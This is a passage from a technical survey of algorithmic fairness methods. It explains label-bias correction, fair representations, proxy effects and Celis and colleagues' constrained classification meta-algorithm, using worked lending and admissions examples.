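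On the Adult dataset, the method cut the violation of demographic parity from 0.117 to 0.004, while the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. On a dataset of crime in US communities, the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. Both error rates are measured against the recorded labels, so some of the errors may be corrections of biased labels.

Jiang and Nachum therefore also ran a test in which they knew the true labels. They took MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". They then used their method to train a classifier, with the target of predicting "2" for 10% of images, the true rate. It classified 96.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 88.2% without correction and 97.9% after training on the true labels. This corruption doesn't fit their model, because multiplying odds can't give an obvious 7 a 20% chance of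 being labelled "2", so the method seems to tolerate some departure from its assumptions. However, they set the target using the correct rate, which an employer wouldn't have.

### Target labels

Kehrenberg and colleagues ask for that rate openly. They suppose that everyone has an unseen target label, the one a fair process would have given, and they train the classifier to predict it. The recorded label is a corrupted copy. During training, the program converts its prediction of the target label into a prediction of the recorded label, and compares that with the data:

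P(recorded = 1 | x, group) = Σ P(recorded = 1 | target, group) × P(target | x)

The sum runs over the two possible target labels. With two groups, the formula uses four conversion probabilities, which follow from the recorded rates and the chosen target rate. Suppose the employer chooses a target rate of 45% for both sexes. The recorded rate for women is 30%, so 30/45, or two-thirds, of women with positive target labels have positive recorded labels, and none of those with negative target labels do. The recorded rate for men is 60%, so all men with positive target labels have positive recorded labels, as do 15/55, or 27%, of those with negative target labels.

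A rejection is then weaker evidence against a woman than against a man. If the classifier gives a woman a 90% chance of a positive target label, the predicted chance that her recorded label is negative is 40%, compared with 7% for a man with the same 90%. Massaging either flips a label or keeps it, but this program can treat a label as partly doubtful.

The main assumption is that errors depend only on a person's group and target label. It would fail if managers were harsher on women with engineering degrees than on other women. This would also violate Jiang and Nachum's model, which allows only one factor per group under demographic parity.

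The two models can also disagree about individuals. For a woman with a recorded probability of 0.3, both give 0.45. At 0.6, the target-label model gives 0.9, while a factor of 1.9 gives 0.74. We can't tell from the recorded labels which model is right, though we can sometimes rule one out. With these settings, the target-label model implies that no woman has a recorded probability above two-thirds. So if 70% of women with a certain degree and experience got positive ratings, and the group was large enough to rule out chance, either the model or the target rate must be wrong.

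Kehrenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the target rate can't be estimated from the biased data. By default, they use the average of the two groups' recorded rates, which limits the loss of accuracy on the recorded labels but isn't evidence about the true ones. The classifier may also miss the target. On the Adult dataset, when the target was equal rates, a group-blind logistic regression raised the ratio of women's to men's selection rates from 0.33 to 0.67, and the group-aware version reached 0.71. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in both cases.

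### Maximum-entropy preprocessing

Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi replace all the training data. Their method builds a probability distribution over every possible combination of features, label and group, including combinations absent from the original data, and draws artificial people from it.

The user supplies a starting distribution q, called the prior, and a list θ of averages that the result must have, such as 50% women. The prior mixes a uniform distribution over all combinations, with weight C, and a reweighed version of the data, with weight 1 − C. The method then finds the distribution p that is closest to q, again by Kullback-Leibler divergence, among all those with the averages in θ. This follows the maximum-entropy principle, which is to assume as little as possible beyond the stated constraints.

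With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2^d combinations, too many to handle one at a time when d is large. But the solution always has the form p(α) ∝ q(α) × exp(λ · α), where α is one combination and λ is a list of d numbers. The program therefore searches only for those d numbers, which Celis and colleagues proved it can do in time polynomial in d. They ran it on a version of the COMPAS data with about 140 billion possible combinations.

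Their fairness theorem concerns p. If the reweighed data satisfy the tau-rule and θ keeps the two groups' sizes within a factor of tau, the ratio of positive rates in p is at least

τ′ = τ − 4δ(1 + τ)/(C + 4δ)

Here δ measures how far p has moved from q. It is the largest difference, across the groups, between the probabilities under p and q of being in that group and having a positive label.

The guaranteed ratio can be much lower than the actual one. Take the employer's data with only sex and rating as attributes, τ = 1 and C = 0.5. Women with positive ratings make up 22.5% of people in the reweighed data and 25% in the uniform distribution, so the prior gives them the average, 23.75%. Requiring 45% positive ratings and 50% women brings their share in p back to 22.5%, and does the same for men with positive ratings. Women and men then have equal rates of positive ratings, a ratio of 1,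 but δ is 0.0125 and the theorem guarantees a ratio of only 0.82. On Adult, Celis and colleagues calculated a guaranteed ratio of 0.23 but observed 0.97.

No theorem guarantees that a classifier trained on the artificial people will be fair. Turning probabilities into decisions can bring back the disparity here too, and the classifier will be used on a real population with its original mix of men and women. In the experiments it did well on Adult, with ratios of 0.95 to 0.96. On the larger COMPAS data the ratios were only 0.85 to 0.91, although the artificial data had ratios of at least 0.97. Accuracy on Adult fell from 80% to 76–77%. This loss is more serious than it looks, because Kamiran and Calders give 76.3% as the baseline for this dataset, roughly what a classifier would get by predicting a low income for everyone.

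Blum and Stangl's recovery theorem takes another route, with a fairness constraint during training instead of edited data.

### Finding the wrong labels

None of these methods identifies which labels are wrong. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) tried to find them in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*. An influence function estimates how the model's loss on one test case would change if a given training example counted for slightly more. It combines the gradients of the loss for the two cases with an approximation of the loss's second derivatives, so the model doesn't have to be retrained. A positive score means the training example makes the test prediction worse. Jørgensen and colleagues averaged each example's scores over all the test cases the model got wrong, and treated high averages as a sign of a wrong label.

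The first test used MNIST images of fours and nines, with 20% of the nines relabelled as fours. At one threshold, the method caught almost 90% of the wrong labels and flagged only 0.40% of the correct ones. That is roughly 1,070 true detections and about 40 false alarms among 11,791 images, few enough for a person to check in an afternoon or two.

The results were much weaker on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, where Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative. Wrong labels still tended to score higher, but many correct ones also scored high. For one misclassified X-ray they examined, only three of the ten most harmful training images had changed labels. They suggest that the model may not have learned the images well enough, and that their approximation, which used only the network's last layer, may have been too crude.

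In both experiments, the researchers planted errors at random within one class and left the test labels unchanged. An employer's test labels would probably come from the same managers who rated the training data. If those managers had rejected a suitable woman, selecting her would count as a mistake, and the correctly labelled women in the training data who led the model to select her would get the harmful scores. The method therefore needs some test labels that don't share the bias, as it did with the face images whose test masks were also too small. The employer would have to obtain those labels separately, perhaps by having independent assessors review a sample of past applications.

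## What does changing the features achieve?

The simplest way to change the features is to delete the protected attribute, but the remaining features may still reveal it. For example, the Adult census data have a column whose values include "husband" and "wife", which indicate sex.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* tested how well a second classifier could guess the protected attribute from the other features. It scored the guesses by AUC, which for sex is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen man. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The AUC for sex was 0.93 on Adult and 0.998 on a set of chest X-rays. For race in the COMPAS data it was only 0.69, so deleting the attribute hides it much better in some datasets than in others.

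### Testing whether the features reveal the group

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) turns this kind of guessing into a test for the 80% rule. It scores the guesses by the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates in the two groups, so blind guessing scores 50%.

The lender from the earlier example approved 68% of group A and 50% of group B. Someone who saw only its decisions could guess "group A" for everyone approved and "group B" for everyone refused. They would be wrong about 32% of group A and 50% of group B, which averages to a balanced error rate of 41%. In general, if the two selection rates are s_A and s_B, the balanced error rate is (1 + s_B − s_A)/2. A lender exactly at the limit of the 80% rule has s_A = s_B/0.8, which gives a balanced error rate of 1/2 − s_B/8.

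With s_B at 50%, this limit is 43.75%. If the best possible guess of a person's group from the features has a higher balanced error rate than that, no classifier that uses those features and approves at least half of group B can break the 80% rule to group B's disadvantage. The test is much harder to pass when few people are selected. For a lender that approves only 5% of group B, the best possible guess must have a balanced error rate of at least 49.4%. The certificate also depends on finding the best possible guess, because a weak guessing program may miss a pattern that a later classifier picks up.

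### Putting both groups on the same scale

For features that fail the test, Feldman and colleagues proposed a repair based on ranks. It handles one numerical feature at a time:

1. Find each person's rank within their own group, such as "higher than 90% of the group".
2. For each rank, look up the value at that rank in every group and take the median. With two groups, this is the midpoint.
3. Give everyone at that rank the median value.

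A person in group g with value y gets the new value M(F_g(y)), where F_g(y) is the person's rank within the group and M(u) is the median across groups of the values at rank u.

In Feldman and colleagues' invented example, women's SAT scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so the repair gives both 625, midway between their scores. The repaired feature has the same distribution in each group, so on its own it carries no information about sex. The repair doesn't change the labels or the order of people within each group.

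The proof covers a single feature, but combinations of features can still reveal the group. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two yes-or-no features. Half of each group has a "yes" on each feature, so neither feature reveals the group by itself, and the repair would leave both unchanged. But the two answers always match in one group and always differ in the other, so together they identify everyone's group.

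To repair a new applicant's features, the lender also needs to know the applicant's group. A man's SAT score of 500 becomes 625, but a woman's 500 becomes about 438, which looks a lot like disparate treatment. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their method resembles real selection practices that have faced legal scrutiny.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between datasets. Feldman and colleagues measured accuracy in predicting the label as one minus the balanced error rate. Full repair lowered it from about 74% to 72% on Adult, but from about 72% to 50%, no better than chance, on a German credit dataset where age was the protected attribute. Moving each value only part of the way to the median can limit the loss, but it leaves some of the difference between groups in place.

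### Learned representations

A program can instead learn a new set of features, called a representation, that hides which group a person belongs to while keeping other information useful for prediction. Richard Zemel and colleagues proposed this in *Learning Fair Representations* (2013). Their program maps people to a set of "prototypes" and is trained to give a random member of each group the same chance of being mapped to any particular prototype. They hoped that others could reuse the representation for new tasks and, in a passage that Lechner and colleagues quote, "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier".

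Later methods often train two neural networks against each other. One network builds the representation, and the other, the adversary, predicts people's group from it. Training penalises the first network when the adversary predicts correctly. Because the adversary takes the whole representation as input, it can detect combinations of features that reveal a person's group, which a feature-by-feature repair would miss.

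Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, state the guarantee that follows. Let Z_A and Z_B be the distributions of the representation in the two groups. For any classifier that uses only the representation:

|s_A − s_B| ≤ total variation distance between Z_A and Z_B

A yes-or-no classifier approves everyone whose representation falls in a certain set. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the two groups' probabilities of falling in any one set, so the groups' selection rates can't differ by more than that. If the distance is 0.05, they differ by at most 5 percentage points, even if the person who trains the classifier wants to discriminate.

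This distance equals one minus twice the lowest achievable balanced error rate, which relates it closely to Feldman and colleagues' test. It is hard to verify in practice. When an adversary fails to guess the group, the true distance may be small, or the adversary may be too weak. The bound applies only to demographic parity, and only in the population where the distance was measured.

### What parity costs when prevalence differs

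Zhao and Gordon also proved a lower bound on error. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference in prevalence. Each mistake adds or removes one approval, so a group's selection rate can differ from its prevalence by at most its error rate. If prevalence is 80% in one group and 50% in the other, a single selection rate must differ from these figures by at least 30 percentage points in total, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more.

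Allowing some difference in selection rates lowers the bound by the same amount:

error in A + error in B ≥ difference in prevalence − difference in selection rates

The theorem covers every algorithm and assumes only a fixed population with yes-or-no labels and decisions. But it gives the minimum error under parity, not how much error parity adds. The lender already gets 20% of each group wrong, a total of 40 points, so the bound of 30 doesn't prove that parity would increase its error. Zhao and Gordon also count errors against the recorded labels, which may be biased.

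Their experiments on the Adult dataset, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes, show how the trade-off can worsen. They trained a neural network with increasing weight on defeating an adversary.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Difference in selection rates | Difference in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 18.9 points | 11.5 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 11.3 points | 10.6 points |
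| 5 | 16.6% | 3.2 points | 10.6 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 2.8 points | 11.2 points |

Most of the improvement in selection rates lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The last step lowered it by another 3.5 points and barely improved selection rates. The difference in error rates hardly changed, although Zhao and Gordon proved that hiding the group can help equalise them. Their theorem requires the best decision rule to be similar in both groups and the labels to contain little noise, and they suggest that the Adult dataset meets neither condition well.

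### Can one representation serve every task?

Lechner and colleagues proved that the reusable representation Zemel and colleagues hoped for is impossible in general. If a classifier approves some people and refuses others, there must be someone it approves in one group and someone it refuses in the other. In a population where half the people are exactly like the first person and half are exactly like the second, the classifier approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. So any representation that lets a classifier distinguish between people also lets it violate demographic parity in some population.

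This doesn't contradict Zhao and Gordon's upper bound, which assumes the population stays the same. A bank that builds a representation from last year's applicants could lose parity when a new branch attracts a different mix of people within each group. Changing only the sizes of the groups would not affect parity, because selection rates are calculated separately for each group.

Equalised odds causes trouble even when the population is fixed. Suppose a representation allows perfect prediction for two tasks, such as whether people will repay a loan and whether they will pay their rent on time. Someone could then use the repayment classifier for the rent task, or the other way round. Lechner and colleagues require every possible classifier to be fair, so each of these must satisfy equalised odds when judged by the other task's labels. This forces the four combinations of the two labels to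 occur in the same proportions in both groups, which means that prevalence must be equal for both tasks. (The tasks must be neither identical nor exact opposites.)

These requirements are demanding, since real classifiers aren't perfectly accurate, few lenders would deliberately use the wrong task's classifier, and real populations rarely consist of only two kinds of people. The theorems leave open how close a representation could come to guaranteeing fairness on a limited range of similar tasks. *Fair Representation* (2021) partly addresses this question by showing that when the conflicts between seven group criteria disappear, a single representation can satisfy all seven exactly, and that it can otherwise guarantee them approximately.

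Lechner and colleagues also show that a feature's effect on fairness depends on which other features the classifier uses. Suppose groups A and B contain equally many defaulters, and a lender wrongly approves one from each. Adding a feature that lets the lender identify only the one in group B would create a gap in false positive rates. But if the lender had already used other features to identify the one in group A, adding the same feature would close an existing gap. A regulator who bans a feature because it seems unfair could therefore make some lenders' decisions less fair.

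### How proxies amplify label bias

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* tested how much features that reveal group membership worsen the effects of label bias. It changed positive labels to negative for the disadvantaged group in the training data and left the test labels unchanged. The table gives the difference in true positive rates between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, with none and then all of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels changed.

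| Dataset and protected attribute | AUC for guessing the attribute | Difference before | Difference after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 1 point | 48 points |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 36 points | 63 points |
| Crime in US communities, race | 0.98 | 33 points | 67 points |
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 8 points | 55 points |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.89 | 9 points | 28 points |
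| German credit, age | 0.79 | 7 points | 25 points |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 17 points | 15 points |
| US employment, race | 0.68 | 5 points | 9 points |

When the features identify women, a classifier can learn to reject women without changing its decisions about men. When they don't, the false negatives in the training data lower its predictions for everyone who resembles the mislabelled people. On the employment data, the true positive rate fell in the advantaged group too. The difference between the groups was small partly because the classifier made mistakes about both, so biased labels can still do harm when the proxies are weak.

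These datasets differ in many other ways, so the researchers also removed features one at a time, starting with the one most correlated with the protected attribute. On Adult, label bias did less damage as the remaining features revealed less about that attribute. Removing only the strongest proxy for marital status greatly reduced unfairness, but the same step made little difference on the employment data.

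### When dropping a useful feature improves prediction

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues worked out when an extra feature makes predictions of the true outcome worse, as it can when labels are biased. Suppose a court uses past arrests to predict future arrests, although it really wants to predict future offences. In one neighbourhood, police make an arrest for half of all offences, and in another for a quarter. The average person with a criminal record commits six offences a year in both places. (All these numbers are invented.)

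Two people were each arrested twice last year. The first, who lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, probably committed about four offences, and the second about eight. If people tend to move halfway back towards the average, the first will commit about five offences this year and the second about seven, leading on average to 2.5 arrests for the first and 1.75 for the second.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
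|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Likely offences last year | 4 | 8 |
| Expected offences this year | 5 | 7 |
| Expected arrests this year | 2.5 | 1.75 |

A model that uses neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, and the court will wrongly conclude that this person is more likely to offend. A model without neighbourhood gives both people the same score, which is still wrong but better than ranking them in the wrong order.

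Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theorem compares a model that uses features X and an extra feature Z with a model that uses only X. Both predict the recorded label as accurately as their features allow. If the predictions of the model with Z are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the true outcome among people with the same X, then the model without Z predicts the true outcome with equal or lower mean squared error. When the prediction of the model with Z is linear in Z, the same result holds if, at each value of X, Z is correlated positively with the label and negatively with the true outcome, or the reverse.

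The theorem doesn't apply when the label equals the true outcome plus random error unrelated to the features. In that case, extra features can only help. A court can calculate how neighbourhood relates to arrests, but it has to make assumptions about how neighbourhood relates to unrecorded crime. When the researchers studied 25,918 felony arrests in one US county, they had to simulate the offences. Leaving out location helped when they assumed that, among people of the same age with the same number of past arrests, those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again. It hurt when they assumed a strong enough relationship in the other direction.

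The data on the hospital programme that predicted cost also include measures of health, which can be used to check the result. Using a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained one model to predict cost from 150 features and another to predict it from 128 of them, leaving out demographics and past spending. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. So a hospital that has only cost labels can still reduce the harm from using them, though it needs some knowledge of health and spending to choose which features to drop.

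### Admissions scores and rubric features

Choosing features by hand is harder when the data are essays and letters. Developers usually use a language model to convert such documents into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested an alternative on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, with most scores between 10 and 17.

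The researchers treated the officers' scores as the truth and made copies with synthetic bias. In the copies, they raised each man's score by a random amount averaging b points and lowered each woman's by a random amount with the same average. They varied b from 0 to 2.5, so the average advantage for men ranged from 0 to 5 points. They then trained models on the biased scores and checked which applicants would fill the top 20% of places.

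The ordinary model used about 1,000 features, mostly from text embeddings, and did not receive the applicants' gender. But a separate model could predict gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%. Isley and colleagues made male and female versions of each application by changing names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender. They defined a model's bias as the average score of the male versions minus that of the female versions.

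Since the added bias depends only on gender, an ideal model adds b times the chance that the applicant is a man and subtracts b times the chance that the applicant is a woman. This leads to the formula:

bias = bias when trained on the original scores + 2b × D

D is the average difference between the male and female versions in the estimated chance that the applicant is a man. It was 91.2%, so the model reproduced nearly all of the bias in the labels. With b = 1, the formula gives −0.67 + 2 × 0.912, or about 1.2 points in favour of the male version. The measured bias matched the formula almost exactly. At b = 2.5, the model admitted almost no women.

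The −0.67 means the model favoured women when it was trained on the original scores. Isley and colleagues think the officers probably weren't biased against men. Text embeddings miss some details of academic performance, and the model may have used gender as a stand-in for them. Adding those details made the bias almost disappear.

The researchers considered three existing remedies:

- **Orthogonalisation** makes the representation independent of gender, as fair representations do. Men and women then get places in proportion to their numbers among the applicants, even if one group is better qualified. The researchers rejected this on theoretical grounds and did not test it.
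- **Redaction** replaces names, pronouns and similar signals with neutral ones before creating the embeddings. Swapping those signals then has no effect, but a model could still guess gender from the redacted documents with an AUC of 81.2%, so it could still learn the bias.
- **Marginalisation** averages the predictions for the male and female versions of each application. This also makes the measured bias zero. But it removed the advantage that stood in for women's missing academic details, and so penalised qualified women.

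Redaction and marginalisation are both built to pass the test of swapping gender signals, so passing it is weak evidence that a model treats men and women fairly.

For their own method, Isley and colleagues worked with admissions officers to turn what the officers say they look for into a rubric of 396 features: 14 about essays, 8 about work history, 39 about recommendation letters and 335 about academic record. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series then scored every application on each feature. Models trained on these features showed almost no bias when gender signals changed. At every level of b, they also selected the group that was most gender-balanced and had the highest original scores.

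Adding the text embeddings to the rubric features improved predictions of the biased scores and worsened predictions of the original scores, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theorem would suggest. Once a model has the rubric features, the embeddings apparently add little information about an applicant's quality but a lot about gender.

The set-up probably favoured the rubric. The officers who helped to write it worked for the programme whose scores served as the truth, so it was likely to capture the qualities that earned high scores. The added bias also depended on gender alone, whereas real assessors might undervalue particular achievements that are more common among women. Isley and colleagues give the example of public service. If biased assessors gave it too little credit, a model trained on their scores would learn to give it too little weight, even with a perfect rubric.

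## How does the method of Celis and colleagues find a fair classifier?

Instead of changing the labels or features, a developer can restrict which classifiers training may choose from. In their 2018 paper, Celis and colleagues gave a general way to find the most accurate classifier that satisfies the tau-rule. They call their method a meta-algorithm because it handles many fairness criteria with one procedure, whereas most earlier methods handled only one or two. It is separate from the maximum-entropy preprocessing that Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi published a year later.

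### Ten kinds of applicant

Suppose a lender has two equally large groups of applicants, and each group contains five equally common kinds of applicant. The table gives the share of each kind who repay, which is their score. (The numbers are invented.)

| Group | Kind 1 | Kind 2 | Kind 3 | Kind 4 | Kind 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

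The most accurate rule approves everyone who scores above 0.5. It approves 60% of group A and 20% of group B, so the ratio of B's approval rate to A's is 0.33. The rule is wrong about 27% of group A and 29% of group B, so its total error is 0.28.

Now suppose the lender must approve at least 60% of each group. Group A already meets this requirement, but in group B the lender has to approve two more kinds of applicant. Choosing those who score 0.45 and 0.4 adds the fewest mistakes. This raises group B's error from 0.29 to 0.35, and the total error from 0.28 to 0.31.

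The lender has in effect lowered group B's threshold from 0.5 to about 0.35 and left group A's at 0.5. With ten kinds of applicant and a minimum selection rate, it is easy to work out by hand whom to approve. Celis and colleagues' method does this for any number of features, and for fairness criteria where the answer is much less obvious.

### Which criteria fit

The method can use a group rate if it can be built from probabilities of the form Pr[f = 1 | G_i, A]. Here f = 1 means approval, G_i means membership of group i, and A is an event that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as repaying the loan. The simplest rates are linear:

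q_i(f) = α₀ + α₁ Pr[f = 1 | G_i, A₁] + α₂ Pr[f = 1 | G_i, A₂] + …

The α's are fixed numbers, which may differ between groups. The selection rate has one term, conditioned only on group membership. The true positive rate also has one term, with A as the event that the applicant repays. Accuracy within a group is linear too, because it equals the share of defaulters, plus the share of repayers times the true positive rate, minus the share of defaulters times the false positive rate.

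The positive predictive value (PPV) is different because it is computed only over approved applicants, and who is approved depends on the classifier. It equals the group's prevalence times its true positive rate, divided by its selection rate. Celis and colleagues call such a quotient of two linear expressions linear-fractional. The false discovery rate, the share of approved applicants who default, is also linear-fractional, as are the corresponding rates among refused applicants.

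### Why the tau-rule can be hard to enforce

Optimisation is much easier when the set of allowed solutions is convex. For classifiers, convexity means that if two rules are allowed, a lender may also choose between them at random for each applicant.

The tau-rule causes no difficulty when the rates are linear. Tossing a coin to choose between two decision rules averages their rates within each group, so if group B's rate is at least 0.8 times group A's under both, it still is after averaging. With predictive parity, a coin toss between two decision rules that satisfy the tau-rule can violate it. The table gives the number of approved applicants who repay under two invented decision rules.

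| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 9 of 10 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Rule 2 | 20 of 40 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Coin toss, on average | 14.5 of 25 (58%) | 20.5 of 25 (82%) |

Each rule satisfies predictive parity exactly, but their mixture has a PPV ratio of 0.71, which fails even the 80% rule. This happens because most approvals in group A come from the rule with the lower PPV, while most in group B come from the one with the higher PPV.

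Celis and colleagues avoid this by giving every group the same fixed lower bound ℓ and upper bound u. Both rules in the table keep each group's PPV between 50% and 90%, and so does the mixture. This always works, because a mixture's PPV in a group lies between the PPVs of the two rules. The lower bound can also be written without a fraction:

Pr[Y = 1, f = 1 | G_i] − ℓ × Pr[f = 1 | G_i] ≥ 0

Approving an applicant adds their score minus ℓ to the left-hand side. If ℓ is 0.8, approving someone who scores 0.9 adds 0.1, which offsets the 0.1 subtracted by approving someone who scores 0.7.

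### Eighty problems instead of one

The lender doesn't know in advance which bounds to use, so the method tries many. It takes a small number ε and solves τ/ε problems, rounded up. In problem j, every group's rate must lie between

(j − 1)ε and jε/τ

With τ = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, there are 80 problems. The first requires all rates to lie between 0 and 0.0125, the second between 0.01 and 0.025, and the last between 0.79 and 1. The method solves each one and keeps the classifier with the lowest error.

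The best classifier that satisfies the tau-rule always fits into one of these problems. If its lowest group rate is 0.483, for example, its highest can't exceed 0.483/0.8, or about 0.604, and problem 49 allows everything from 0.48 to 0.6125. The search therefore can't end with a higher error than that classifier's. And because each lower bound is τ times the upper bound minus ε, whichever classifier the search returns satisfies

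lowest rate ≥ τ × highest rate − ε

The example with ten kinds of applicant shows the effect of ε. The best rule with a ratio of 0.8 approves 60% of group A and 48% of group B, which requires the lender to approve a random 40% of the group B applicants who score 0.4. The total error is 0.298. Problem 48 allows approval rates from 47% to 60%, so the search would approve 47% of group B instead and report a slightly lower error of 0.297. The ratio is then 0.783, just short of the target.

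This shortfall matters more when approvals are rare. If the highest selection rate is 5%, the guarantee with τ = 0.8 and ε = 0.01 allows the lowest to be 3%, a ratio of only 0.6. A smaller ε reduces the shortfall but requires solving more problems. Adding a second criterion also requires more, because the method has to try every pair of intervals. With the same τ and ε, two criteria need 6,400 problems.

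For linear rates, Celis and colleagues also give a version that doesn't need the search. It imposes the tau-rule directly, so it requires solving only one problem and has no ε. It needs a separate constraint for every ordered pair of groups, so ten groups require 90 constraints.

### From constraints to thresholds

Each problem still asks for the most accurate classifier within certain bounds. Celis and colleagues solve it with Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique that replaces each constraint with a reward or penalty. The classifier now has to minimise

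Pr[f ≠ Y] − 2 Σ λ_i q_i(f)

A positive λ_i rewards the classifier for raising group i's rate, and a negative λ_i penalises it. (The paper leaves out the 2 when it introduces this formula, but uses it in the proof.)

The next step is to rewrite the error as a sum over approved applicants. A lender that refuses everyone is wrong about all the repayers, so its error is the overall prevalence π. Approving someone with score η(x) changes the probability of a mistake from η(x) to 1 − η(x). Therefore

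Pr[f ≠ Y] = π + E[(1 − 2η(X)) f(X)]

A linear group rate is also a sum over approved applicants, apart from a constant. The whole expression to be minimised becomes a constant minus 2E[s(X) f(X)], where

s(x) = η(x) − 0.5 + Σ λ_i ψ_i(x)

Each applicant contributes to this separately, so the lender can minimise the total by approving exactly those for whom s(x) is positive. Without the last term, this is the ordinary rule of approving everyone above 0.5. The last term is a bonus or penalty, in which ψ_i(x) measures how much approving an applicant with features x raises group i's rate. In general,

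ψ_i(x) = Σ_j α_j × Pr[G_i, A_j | X = x] / Pr[G_i, A_j]

For selection rates, this simplifies to Pr[G_i | X = x] / Pr[G_i]. A group-blind classifier therefore bases each person's bonus on how likely they are to belong to the group, given their features. If the groups are equally large and λ_B is 0.075, an applicant whose features indicate a 90% chance of being in group B gets a bonus of 0.135, and one with a 20% chance gets 0.03.

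A group-aware classifier knows each applicant's group, so everyone in group i gets the same bonus, λ_i / Pr[G_i]. This is equivalent to giving the group its own threshold:

threshold for group i = 0.5 − λ_i / Pr[G_i]

With λ_A = 0 and λ_B = 0.075, the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.35, as in the example. Equal opportunity also gives each group its own threshold, but the bonus grows with the score, because approving a likely repayer raises the true positive rate more. The threshold for group i becomes 0.5 / (1 + λ_i / Pr[G_i, Y = 1]).

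The threshold formula also shows why thresholds change more for smaller groups. Under exact demographic parity between two groups, one multiplier lowers one group's threshold and raises the other's. If group B makes up 10% of applicants, its threshold falls nine times as far as group A's rises. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) explains that smaller shifts preserve more accuracy and that a shift in the larger group affects more people.

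### Finding the multipliers

Celis and colleagues prove that suitable multipliers exist and that they solve the following problem:

minimise E[(s(X))₊] + Σ (α₀ − u_i) λ_i + Σ (u_i − ℓ_i)(λ_i)₊

The subscript ₊ means that negative values count as zero, and α₀ is the constant in group i's rate. This function is convex in the multipliers, so a program that moves downhill can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. The slope with respect to λ_i is the group's current rate minus its lower bound when λ_i is positive, and the current rate minus its upper bound when λ_i is negative. The program therefore raises a group's bonus while its rate is too low and raises its penalty while its rate is too high.

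In the example, group B starts with a selection rate of 0.2 and a lower bound of 0.6.

| λ_B | Threshold for group B | Selection rate | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.025 | 0.5 to 0.45 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 0.025 to 0.05 | 0.45 to 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Just above 0.1 | Just below 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.2 |

Any value of λ_B from 0.05 to 0.1 solves the problem. But if the program returns exactly 0.05, the threshold is 0.4, and a rule that approves only people above the threshold will refuse everyone who scores 0.4. Group B's selection rate is then 40% instead of 60%, even though the multiplier is correct.

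Celis and colleagues' proof doesn't deal with ties like this one. The usual solution is to approve some of the tied applicants at random, as in the rule that approves 48% of group B. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) gives each group its own probability of approval, which applies only to people exactly on that group's threshold. Ties rarely matter when scores vary smoothly, but they can matter a great deal when a model uses a few yes-or-no features and many people share the same score.

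When there are too many combinations of features to add up, the program estimates the slope from one randomly drawn person at a time and adjusts the multipliers slightly after each draw. Celis and colleagues prove that this converges if the best multipliers are bounded and no relevant group is vanishingly small. Their bound on the number of steps increases as the smallest group shrinks. For selection rates in two groups, the bound is proportional to 4 + 4/(share of the smaller group). If the multipliers are the same size, the program may therefore need about 34 times as many steps when the smaller group makes up 1% of the population as when the two groups are equal.

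The multipliers also determine how much the constraint reduces accuracy. The error rises by twice the average of |η(x) − 0.5| over the whole population, with people whose decisions don't change counted as zero. In the example, the decision changes for two kinds of applicant, each a tenth of the population, with scores 0.05 and 0.1 away from 0.5, so the error rises by 2 × (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.1), or 0.03. The increase is small when many people in the disadvantaged group score just below 0.5.

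### Predictive parity

Earlier researchers had left predictive parity as an open problem. For example, *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), by Alekh Agarwal and colleagues, allows constraints on rates that are conditional on an event such as repayment, but the event can't depend on the classifier. PPV is conditional on approval, which the classifier decides, so Celis and colleagues say this framework can't represent it directly. The important step is replacing the ratio with fixed bounds, because the constraint is then no longer conditional on approval and Agarwal and colleagues' framework could probably handle it too.

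Predictive parity needs two multipliers for each group, ν for the lower bound and ζ for the upper bound. A group-aware classifier approves an applicant if

η − 0.5 + ν(η − ℓ) + ζ(u − η) > 0

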